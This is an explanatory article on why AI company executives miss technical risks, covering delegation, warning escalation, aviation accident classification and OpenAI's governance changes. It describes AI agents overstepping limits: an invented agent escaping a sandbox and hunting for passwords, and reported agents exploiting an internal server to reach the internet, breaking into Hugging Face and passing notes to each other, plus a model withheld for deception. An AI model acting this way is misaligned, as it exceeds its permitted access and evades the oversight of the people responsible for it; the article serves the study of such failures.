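# Oversight failures in AI development when executives delegate without supervising technical work

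## How technical work is delegated and supervised in an AI company

An oversight failure in AI development occurs when a serious risk arises in a company's technical work and its executives fail to learn of it, understand it, or act on it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Their chief executives answer for how the models behave, but other people make most of the choices that shape that behaviour, such as what a model is trained on, how staff test it, and which computers it can reach. Large organisations of every kind delegate this way, and AI companies differ mainly in degree. Their work is highly specialised, changes within months, and increasingly passes through AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools such as a shell or a browser.

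### Delegating a task and abandoning it

Delegation means giving someone else the authority to decide or act while remaining answerable for the result. Economists call the person who receives that authority the "agent", but "subordinate" is clearer for a human because "agent" now suggests software. Supervision means that the manager keeps reading, questioning, sampling and correcting the delegated work. Oversight is the wider duty of executives and directors to ensure that somebody finds risks, reports them and deals with them. A director can fulfil it without inspecting the work in person. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority.

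Delegating technical work differs from abandoning it in what the manager still checks. Suppose a head of research lets an engineer configure a training run. The head forbids internet access, reads one configuration in twenty, asks each Friday for a list of exceptions, and agrees in advance with the engineer on escalation triggers, the events that require a phone call at any hour. This is delegation, and it takes perhaps an hour a week. If the head first hears of the configuration when something breaks, the head has abandoned the task, whatever the organisation chart shows. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, made the same point about military and civil aviation: subordinates need the freedom to decide for themselves, but the supervisor remains accountable.

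### Decisions below the executive level

Five kinds of technical decision matter most here. Companies publish more about how decisions are made at senior levels than at lower ones, so the division of labour below is simplified.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Who normally settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Which tasks the model practises, which tools it holds, what earns a reward | Research engineers |
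| Evaluation settings | How much time and how many attempts the model gets, which safeguards are off | Evaluation and safety engineers |
| Network access | Which other computers the model can reach, and who may grant exceptions | Infrastructure and security engineers |
| Monitoring | Which logs to keep, what sets off an alert, who reads it | Safety and security engineers |
| Release tests | Which tests a model must pass, at what score, in which version | Safety staff together with the product team |

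An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Staff often switch off some safeguards to run one, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. This makes the network settings around an evaluation more important than they seem.

Some of these choices are also spending decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% in extra computing, so an engineer who decides how much to monitor is also deciding how much research the company can run. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*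 (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and its research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure doesn't include the time a warning takes to reach someone who may give the instruction, which depends on decision rights, the written statement of who may approve, pause or stop an activity.

No single person sees all of this work. Research heads follow training results, computing budgets and schedules. Safety staff read evaluation scores and a sample of transcripts. Security staff watch access records and network traffic, often without knowing what behavior a given training run rewards.

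The chief executive of an AI company mostly sees the conclusions of technical work. OpenAI, for example, has published its arrangement in its safety framework, which sets out what safeguards different model capabilities require and who decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the internal group works from two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The board committee is further from the technical work. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership will brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the directors learn about those evaluations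 from the people they oversee.

### One warning on its way up

In this invented case, an AI company plans to release a model in nine days. On Tuesday evening an engineer reads the logs of a hacking evaluation. In each of its 400 runs, the model works as an AI agent and tries to break into practice machines inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In three runs the agent reached a server outside the sandbox, where the company builds its own software. In March somebody had added an exception to the network rules for a different test and never removed it. The agent searched the server for passwords and found none. Sixty other sandboxes use a copy of the same rules.

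The engineer alerts the on-call responder, the person on duty that night for urgent faults. The responder starts with triage, separating false alarms from real incidents and giving each real one a severity level. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, likewise begins the response to a critical safety incident with "detection and triage".) The severity level determines who else gets a call. Since the agent took nothing, the responder assigns a low level, deletes the exception in that one sandbox and leaves a note for the morning.

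On Wednesday the team lead reads the note and sees two problems. Checking the other sixty sandboxes would take four engineers two days. The model also looked for passwords on a machine outside the exercise without being told to, which may be a problem with the model rather than the network. She writes a paragraph to the head of safety.

The head of safety has eleven other items to settle before the release. He asks for the three transcripts, reads them, and recommends a one-week delay so that staff can check the sandboxes and repeat the evaluation. The chief executive receives a one-page summary with the recommendation, the cost of the delay and two sentences on the cause, asks a question about the passwords, and agrees. A month later, the board's safety committee hears that the company found a containment fault before a release and postponed it. The committee can ask who now reviews network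 exceptions, but it can't easily find out what the chief executive's summary left out.

Four hundred logs have been reduced to a note, a paragraph, a page and a line in a briefing. Some of this condensing is necessary because executives couldn't read all the logs, and economists have built mathematical models of its drawbacks. Information also has to travel down, because an engineer who never hears what happened to a warning has less reason to send the next one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how this works in air traffic control. Supervisors report incidents to design, management, safety and legal teams, who go to the regulator if necessary. Those teams then tell controllers what has changed in procedure.

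Research on AI risk has paid less attention to communication, monitoring and reporting than to testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, but omits those three topics to keep the survey manageable.

### Five ways the chain can fail

The warning in the invented example arrived. It could have failed in five ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

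1. Nobody produces a warning. The company's monitors watch for traffic to the public internet, the build server is internal, and no engineer happens to read the logs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, and not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were services already in use by customers, and the share in training or testing could be quite different, but the figure suggests how much can depend on somebody noticing. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, of the kind that mature high-risk industries run, and the three runs in the example were a near miss.

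2. Somebody has the warning and does not pass it up. The responder closes the ticket as fixed, or the team lead decides that the matter can wait until after the release. Malice is rarely necessary. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths, incomplete incident classification and weak change control among the conditions that influence whether staff detect and contain a technical failure.

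3. The warning reaches the top and the people there do not understand it. The chief executive reads "sandbox misconfiguration, three runs, patched" and takes it for housekeeping. Every word is true. The password search and the sixty other sandboxes have dropped out.

4. Leaders understand the warning and override it. The chief executive knows that sixty sandboxes remain unchecked and releases on time because a rival is about to launch. Executives have to accept some risks, so an override is not a failure merely because a subordinate disagreed. It becomes an oversight failure when the risk is serious and the leader leaves it unaddressed.

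5. Someone bypasses the approval step. The product team gives the model to fifty customers as a "preview", a word that does not appear in the release rules, and the head of safety finds out afterwards. The people with authority to refuse never had a decision to make.

It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether leaders misunderstood a warning or overrode it, because the answer depends on what they were thinking. Shappell and Wiegmann describe the airliner that crashed into the Potomac River near Washington in January 1982. The first officer said that the engine instruments did not look normal, but the captain repeatedly rebuffed him and continued the take-off. The captain died in the crash, so nobody could ask him whether he had understood the warning. In a company, minutes and written reasons for decisions can settle the question if someone kept them.

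Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can complete their safety processes in full and still cause a catastrophe. Their examples are the *Challenger* shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Because these cases were selected for being disasters, they show that this can happen but not how often.

### The aviation classification and its use for AI

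Accident investigators had the same difficulty decades ago. They kept ending their search for causes at the pilot, and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is an attempt to make them look further. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military services and civil aviation. They started from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up, and set out to define those holes.

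An investigator using HFACS works backwards from the crash through four levels: unsafe acts (a pilot's errors and rule-breaking), their preconditions (fatigue, poor communication in the cockpit), unsafe supervision, and organisational influences such as budgets, working climate and procedures. Unsafe supervision has four categories. The aviation cases in this table come from Shappell and Wiegmann, and the AI cases are invented to match them.

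| Category | In aviation | In the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate supervision | Nobody gives a crew member training in crew coordination | The team lead never tells engineers when to alert the on-call responder |
| Inappropriately planned operations | A supervisor sends two inexperienced pilots into known bad weather at night | A manager puts a new engineer on call alone in release week |
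| Failure to correct a known problem | After a fatal crash, colleagues say they "knew it would happen to him some day" | The lead knows that old network exceptions pile up and leaves them there |
| Supervisory violations | A supervisor lets someone fly without a current licence | The head of safety signs the release form before the evaluation ends |

These categories describe what a supervisor did or failed to do, whereas the five failures describe where a warning stopped, so one event can fall under both. For example, the responder who closes the ticket may never have been taught about severity levels, which is inadequate supervision at the level above. Shappell and Wiegmann apply similar reasoning to routine rule-breaking, saying that an investigator who finds a rule everybody bends should next look for the people in authority who allow it. The US Department of the Interior, in *Supervisory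 Factors* (2009), used the four categories to show its aviation managers that they too could be part of the chain of events.

A chief executive usually belongs to the organisational level, since executives set budgets, the pace of work and reporting lines, and seldom supervise engineers directly. Shappell and Wiegmann observe that safety professionals often miss errors at this level because they lack a clear framework. They add that in organisations without anonymous reporting or safety audits, managers are often unaware of problems before an accident.

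In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite HFACS as an example the AI field can learn from and propose their own chain of causes. The chain consists of system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the code around it), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts). This scheme would work well for part of the invented case. The reachable server is a contextual factor and the search for passwords is a cognitive error, and the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep would show both.

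But their scheme puts the AI agent where HFACS puts the pilot and has no level for supervision, so the forgotten exception, the low severity rating and the release decision would have no heading of their own. A company that wanted the full aviation chain would have to add that level itself. Sidhu and colleagues, who count the scheme among methods for analysing single incidents, recommend keeping records that would supply part of the material. These records cover oversight structures and approval and escalation pathways, so that investigators can tell whether a governance choice contributed to an incident.

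It would inherit some known weaknesses of HFACS. *Going beyond 'human error'* (2018) reports that HFACS does not always bring out the deeper causes of a failure, and describes how the researcher Andrew Miranda used statistical analysis of 95 severe incidents to find the outside influences behind "human error". Inglis, Smithson and colleagues (2010) note in *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that HFACS also rests on the idea of accidents as chains of events. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) counts the Swiss cheese model among older conceptions that treat failure as random, and argues that risk depends on how a system is built, so designing a hazard out is better than guarding against it. In the example, a sandbox with no physical route to the build server would have needed no warning. The four supervisory categories are still useful for sorting out who knew what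 and who should have checked.

### Growth, release dates and reorganisation

Every step in the invented chain relied on something that is hard to maintain in a fast-moving company. The engineer knew whom to alert, the team lead had been there long enough to find the password search odd, and the head of safety had time to read three transcripts.

Growth weakens the first two. New staff do not yet know which oddities matter, their managers may be just as new, and more systems produce more alerts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that high alert volumes burden the people who have to check them. A tired responder has a strong incentive to choose the lower severity level. Under HFACS, this is a planning fault. Shappell and Wiegmann describe senior managers who increase the pace of operations until a supervisor's staff is overextended, and the supervisor then makes poor pairings because no good ones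 are left.

Short release schedules leave less time for supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reports that air traffic organisations often run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it, whereas the invented company had nine days. Rules can also become outdated. When OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, much of it dated back to 2023, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But executives choose the schedule. That same month, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI held back work that did not meet its new security requirements. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten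 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Reorganisation changes who is in the chain of delegation. In 2024 OpenAI listed Aleksander Madry as its head of preparedness, a post covering catastrophic risks. A later head, Candela, also left the post, and OpenAI put its safety governance under an internal group whose leadership rotates every year, as Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety, left in July 2026. OpenAI appointed an interim successor and placed the safety department under Glaese, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

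Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development. A rotating chair also brings in new perspectives. But a warning about a research project may now pass through an executive who is also responsible for research, and each new chair has to learn which warnings are unusual. None of these reports shows that a warning was lost because of a reorganisation. They do show that responsibility can become unclear, which matters when an engineer has an urgent warning and needs to know which team to contact. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

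## Four explanations of why executives miss technical risks

People who have run, studied or resigned from technical organisations disagree about why executives miss serious risks. Some blame leaders who stopped inspecting the work themselves. Others reply that no leader could inspect enough of it, and that companies lack anyone independent to report what managers leave out. Several former OpenAI employees say that leaders heard the concerns and chose speed. In its account of its 2026 security incident, OpenAI gives more weight to novelty, because the people in charge did not yet see the significance of what its agents did. These are the inspection, reporting-line, priorities and novelty explanations. Each calls for a different remedy, so a company that accepts the wrong explanation may not fix the real fault.

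### Leaders stopped inspecting the work

Hyman Rickover was the US Navy admiral whose team designed and built the first nuclear submarine. In *Doing a Job* (1982), taken from a speech at Columbia University, he argued that subordinates learn what matters from their leader. If the leader ignores details, so will they. Engineering projects fail when people neglect details, and no policy can rescue them afterwards. A leader therefore needs "simple and direct means to find out what is going on". Rickover estimated that he spent about 99% of his time on what others might call petty details.

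Some forty key people reported to him frequently and directly, including the commanding officers of nuclear ships, the heads of schools and laboratories, and representatives at manufacturers' plants and shipyards. He insisted that they tell him "in plain English" about the problems they had found, on any subject. He distrusted "management information systems", which extract the details a busy executive needs to know, because an official who relies on them too heavily loses touch with the work. A one-page summary for a chief executive does the same thing on a smaller scale.

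Rickover combined this scrutiny with a lot of freedom. His organisation had no formal job descriptions or organisation charts. He made one person responsible for each area of equipment, from design to maintenance, so that he knew whom to ask when something went wrong. He also objected to the Defense Department's practice of moving officers every few years, just as they had begun to learn the job. The same objection applies to OpenAI's internal safety group, whose leadership rotates every year.

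Andrew Grove, who supervised engineering and manufacturing at the chip maker Intel in its early years and later ran the company, thought that a manager could inspect much less and still stay in control. Grove wrote in *High Output Management* (1983) that "delegation without follow-through is abdication". But checking every detail would be like a factory testing every item it makes. He took three rules from quality control instead:

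- Check early, while mistakes are cheap to fix. A manager should read the rough draft of a report, before the subordinate has spent time polishing it.
- Look into details at random, and only enough to be reasonably sure that the work is on course.
- Check more or less often according to the subordinate's "task-relevant maturity", meaning experience with this particular task and past performance on it. General ability and seniority do not count.

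Under the last rule, an engineer at an AI company who has fifteen years' experience but is running a thousand AI agents with hacking tools for the first time is a beginner at that task and should get the closest supervision. Executives tend to do the opposite and leave the newest work to the experts. In *What Is Founder Mode*, the founder Tom Blomfield describes the same tendency in start-ups, where founders are too nervous to overrule executives who are "supposed to be 'experts'".

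Leaders who feel out of their depth can learn from their subordinates, as Andrew Grove did. When Intel was young, he knew very little about memory devices, its first product line, so two subordinates gave him private lessons while he took notes. He also described how Intel managers approved purchases of expensive equipment. They asked the person making the request specific questions and approved it if the answers were convincing, which let them judge the thinking without redoing it. Similarly, an executive at an AI company who reads "sandbox misconfiguration, three runs, patched" can ask how many other sandboxes use the same rules without knowing how to configure one.

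Grove and Rickover would have disagreed about how a manager should spend the week. Grove recommended six to eight subordinates for a manager whose work is mainly supervision, with about half a day a week for each. At that rate, Rickover's forty subordinates would have taken twenty working days a week. Rickover saw no need for a limit if capable people needed only a few moments of his time, whereas Grove thought that a meeting of less than an hour tends to keep a subordinate to simple matters. Grove also warned against meddling, or dictating detailed actions to the person responsible. Staff who experience enough of it show less initiative and start referring their problems to their superiors.

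The investor Paul Graham applied the argument to Silicon Valley companies in his essay *Founder Mode* (2024). He wrote that managers are conventionally taught to treat parts of the organisation chart as "black boxes", telling their direct reports what to do and staying out of how they do it. Many founders had told him that this advice damaged their companies. He thought this was partly because senior executives are often "very skilled at managing up", or looking good to their superiors. He predicted that skip-level meetings, in which a leader talks to people below their direct reports, would become normal among founders. As an example of what else founders might do, he cited Steve Jobs's annual retreat for the 100 people Jobs considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

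Rickover and Grove described their own methods in organisations that did well, and Graham passed on what successful founders had told him. None of the three compared these leaders with others who inspected just as closely and failed. Graham's main example, Airbnb, is a success as measured by free cash flow, which is little evidence of safety. He acknowledged that a founder cannot run a company of 2,000 people as if it had 20, that some founders will use the idea as an excuse for never delegating, and that the black-box approach at least limits the damage a bad chief executive can do. The last point matters here because closer control from the top reduces risk only if the person at the top wants to hear about risks.

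### Leaders had no independent source of information

A chief executive could follow all of Grove's advice and still depend on people with a stake in what they report. In the invented case of the forgotten network exception, the head of safety reported on a problem in his own area, and the board's committee heard about it from company leadership. An account can become more favourable as it moves up that chain even if nobody lies.

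The researcher Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the best-developed version of this argument for AI companies. It has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably in a new model and go undetected, and the resulting risks are inherently difficult to assess.
2. Companies increasingly split risk management among several teams, such as legal, compliance and cybersecurity. Without coordination, these teams duplicate some work and leave gaps elsewhere.
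3. A board needs assurance from people who neither do the work nor answer to the executives who run it.
4. Leading AI developers do not seem to follow best practices in risk governance.

Schuett's remedy is an internal audit team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. He expects it to find ineffective practices and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, so an engineer whose manager has shelved a warning could take it to the auditors instead.

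Shappell and Wiegmann's warning about organisations without safety audits supports Schuett's case. Rickover believed strongly in personal inspection, but he also wanted "an independent and impartial review" of all work, because even the most dedicated people make mistakes.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The last problem may be the hardest in AI. An auditor can easily confirm that someone signed the form for a network exception, but it takes a good security engineer to see that the exception allows access to the build server. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other fields, and he found no investigation of its benefits and limits at leading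 AI developers. Fraud is also an old problem with well-known signs, so it is probably easier to audit than AI development.

This explanation also applies more to directors than to executives. A board can learn from an audit report that the chief executive is neglecting a risk, but the report is much less useful for alerting the chief executive to day-to-day problems, such as an agent that has been looking for passwords.

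### Leaders heard the concerns and chose speed

Jan Leike's account of OpenAI makes it unlikely that its leaders were unaware of his safety concerns. He and Ilya Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Fortune (2025) later quoted him as saying he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership", so the leaders had probably heard his views.

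Leike's most concrete complaint was about resources. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Leike wrote that in recent months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". The priorities explanation is therefore partly about budgets. Computing power is scarce, and products bring in money that rivals threaten to take away. Better information for executives would change little, because safety work will tend to lose out unless it has protected resources, its leaders can stop a release, or someone outside the company penalizes the company for neglecting it.

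OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team almost as soon as the team's leaders left. *Lawfare* concluded that the best explanation seemed to be that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but this goes further than the evidence. A company can dissolve a team because its leaders have gone. Leike's statement about general neglect shows that executives knew a senior researcher thought safety was losing out, but not that they rejected a warning about a specific technical fault.

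Other former employees describe a similar loss of influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He said the decisive change came in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and three directors concerned with the safety of highly capable AI lost their seats. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

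In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long report that assembled complaints of this kind. It drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, according to Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). Much of the material had already appeared in the press. The collection is useful for seeing how many people complained and about what, but it is weaker as corroboration, because reprinting a claim does not make it more certain. The report called for changes in governance and leadership, and OpenAI again did not respond to a request for comment.

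Much of the Files concerns Altman. Nolan notes that accounts of Altman's 2023 dismissal attributed it to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. If those concerns were justified, they support two explanations. An executive who knows about a risk and tells the directors too little has made a choice about priorities, and the directors have no independent way to learn about the risk.

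The most detailed recent criticism came from David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the necessary care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he believes this method makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

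Leike described people who weighed safety against products and favoured the products, while Robinson described people who were sure they could have both. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes a passage in which their approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". An executive with that outlook can fully understand a warning and still sincerely believe that someone will fix the problem in time. Rickover called this temptation a human inclination to hope that things will work out despite the evidence, and recalled having to recommend that Congress end a project it had funded largely on his word.

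Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough fail-safes for the flight to survive that mistake, but AI companies do not yet have the equivalent. In passages of the essay reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Robinson said that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this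 nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also pointed to stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and better real-time monitoring. On 28 September, days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to *Voice of Sikkim*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. In that case, a warning apparently reached people who could act on it and did. A critic could reply that this happened after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another one would have hurt the company far more than a delay, and a single cancellation isn't enough to settle who is right.

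Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson was not a programmer and that his team worked as a conduit between the people who built the models and the public. He could compare how much care went into a dozen launches, but that doesn't mean he knew what the chief executive had heard about any one fault. He has acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but maintains that the decision to speak out was his own. All testimony from people who resign also has a selection problem, because employees who raised a concern and saw their leaders deal with it have no reason to write an essay about it.

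Robinson's essay did persuade at least one person who stayed, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. In a reply that Mowshowitz also reprinted, Achiam called Robinson sober and thoughtful and agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. But he gave a different reason for the urgency, writing that practices that were good enough a year earlier could not prevent serious incidents with the models of 2026.

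### Nobody recognised the danger

If Achiam is right, executives may have missed risks because their whole organisation had an outdated picture of what models could do. OpenAI gives a similar explanation in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Some tasks needed software packages, so engineers let agents fetch them from an internal server and blocked direct access to the public sources. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in that server and used it to reach the internet. They had also used the server to leave each other notes, which it was not designed for.

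The report says that the significance of these messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. It also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The appeal to hindsight is a serious argument, because after an accident the few signs that pointed to it are easy to pick out, and people forget the many others that looked just as odd but led nowhere. Warning signs are even harder to recognize during a hacking evaluation, because when agents start scanning a network, the obvious conclusion is that the test is working.

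Security and alignment departments can also each follow their own rules carefully and find nothing to report in such behaviour. Alignment is the field concerned with whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI's report discusses lessons for the two fields separately and adds that the company is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation. An agent that uses the password it was given to leave a note for another agent has not broken into anything, so a security engineer may see no breach. The agent has not failed a safety test either, because nobody wrote one for leaving notes.

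If this is what went wrong, more inspection would not have helped much, because an executive reading the same logs would have been just as puzzled. An independent auditor with a list of known risks would not have helped much either. The remedy is to build safeguards that work even when nobody has predicted the failure. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment, and a more centralised response to incidents. The report also says that security controls must be independent of one another, so that one unknown flaw does not defeat them all. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about such precautions, arguing that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in some complex systems.

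"Nobody at any level" overstates OpenAI's evidence, however. Its report says that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the break-in. The sentence about leaders covers those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and leaves open what more senior executives knew. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in blaming the novelty of the problem. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved, but an assessment of the models' behaviour doesn't establish what managers knew.

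An exchange over Robinson's essay suggests a better test of novelty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, because if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that by deploying it. Brundage then distinguished between learning things that can only be learned through experience and shipping products with "already-known flaws". By the same distinction, novelty is a reasonable explanation for an internal incident if nobody had seen the flaw before, but if staff had already recorded it, someone has to explain why the work continued.

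### How the four explanations fit together

All four explanations can be true of one event. In a worse version of the invented case, the company releases its model on time and the agent's habit of searching for passwords causes a breach. The responder had never seen an agent do that and rated it a minor fault. The team lead disagreed but could report only to a manager who had a release to finish. The chief executive read one page and asked no questions. They were all working to a nine-day schedule that the chief executive had set. An investigator could write an accurate report that focused on any one of these facts.

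One of these causes may also lead to another. An executive who fills the calendar with launches has no time to read transcripts, and one who puts growth first may never hire auditors. In both cases, the lack of inspection or independent reporting would result from a decision about priorities. Novelty can explain why people misread a new kind of behaviour the first time, but not why they misread it again after investigating it.

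The remedies are harder to combine. Founder mode gives the chief executive more control over technical work, which is the wrong remedy if the chief executive is the one who keeps choosing speed. Internal audit gives the board evidence against such a person, but auditors who mostly check compliance may miss a danger that nobody has listed. There is more agreement about redundancy. Rickover's independent reviews, Robinson's fail-safes and the independent security controls in OpenAI's report are all designed so that when some person or safeguard fails, that failure doesn't decide the outcome.

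### Where they disagree

Part of the dispute over whether a warning existed is about what counts as a warning. Rickover would probably count an odd line in a log, since he thought it was the leader's job to look for problems. Defenders of the novelty explanation would require more, such as a message in which someone says what could go wrong. Investigators therefore need to establish who saw a sign and what that person thought it meant at the time.

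Grove's lessons in memory design suggest that a leader can learn enough to ask useful questions about an unfamiliar technology, although he was already an experienced semiconductor researcher, and an executive without a technical background would have more to learn. A reviewer can test whether technical difficulty explains why a chief executive missed a danger by checking whether specialists with time to study the logs saw it. If they saw it at once, the difficulty was not the reason, but if they also missed it, it is unfair to expect the chief executive to have seen it.

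The explanations differ most over personal liability, which could either improve oversight or weaken it. Rickover told Congress in 1982, in testimony printed by The New York Review of Books, that many corporate executives try to escape moral and legal liability "by insulating themselves from the details". If he was right, a law that punishes leaders only for what they knew gives them a reason not to look. Punishing them for failing to find out as well would remove that reason. But people cannot avoid a danger they have no way to foresee, and staff who fear prosecution may put less in writing.

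The table gives what each explanation predicts. The entries on liability are inferences from the logic of each argument.

| Point of disagreement | Inspection | Reporting line | Priorities | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a warning exist? | Yes, in the work itself, for any leader who looked | Yes, among staff who had no independent way to report it | Yes, and someone had stated it plainly | No, only signs that made sense afterwards |
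| How far did it travel? | As far as a manager, who condensed it for the executive | As far as the first manager with a reason to soften or hold it | To the executives who set schedules and budgets | Nowhere, or upwards as a routine fault |
| Could a leader have understood it? | Yes, by learning the basics and asking specific questions | Yes, with an independent specialist to explain it | Yes, and the leader did, or trusted too readily in a later fix | Not at the time, and neither could the specialists |
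| Do formal channels carry such warnings? | Badly, because they filter out detail; direct contact works better | Yes, if the people who run them do not answer to management | Yes, but leaders can overrule what arrives | Only after someone has recognised the danger |
| Does personal liability change conduct? | Yes, if ignorance is no defence, because leaders will then look | Yes, mainly by making directors demand independent reports | Yes, if the penalty outweighs the gain from moving fast | Very little, and it may discourage frank reporting |

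## Why warnings weaken on their way up a company

The four explanations differ on how far a warning travels before it stops. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how warnings move up organizations, and they have several accounts of how an alarming observation can reach the top as a routine item. In some, everyone in the chain is honest and competent, while in others the outcome depends on what the messenger wants or fears.

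### Loss at every layer

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that control loss, the distortion of orders and reports as they pass through layers of management, helps limit how large companies grow. He supposed that each subordinate carries out only a fraction *a* of what a superior intends, where *a* is between 0 and 1. After two layers, *a* × *a* of the original intention survives, and after *n* layers, *aⁿ* survives.

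The same arithmetic applies to reports going up. In the invented case of the forgotten network exception, the engineer's warning reached the chief executive in four transfers. If each transfer preserved 80% of the content, the chief executive received 41% of the original warning, and the board's committee, one transfer later, received 33%. If each transfer had preserved 90%, the chief executive would have received 66%. Removing one layer while keeping the 80% rate would have raised the chief executive's share to 51%.

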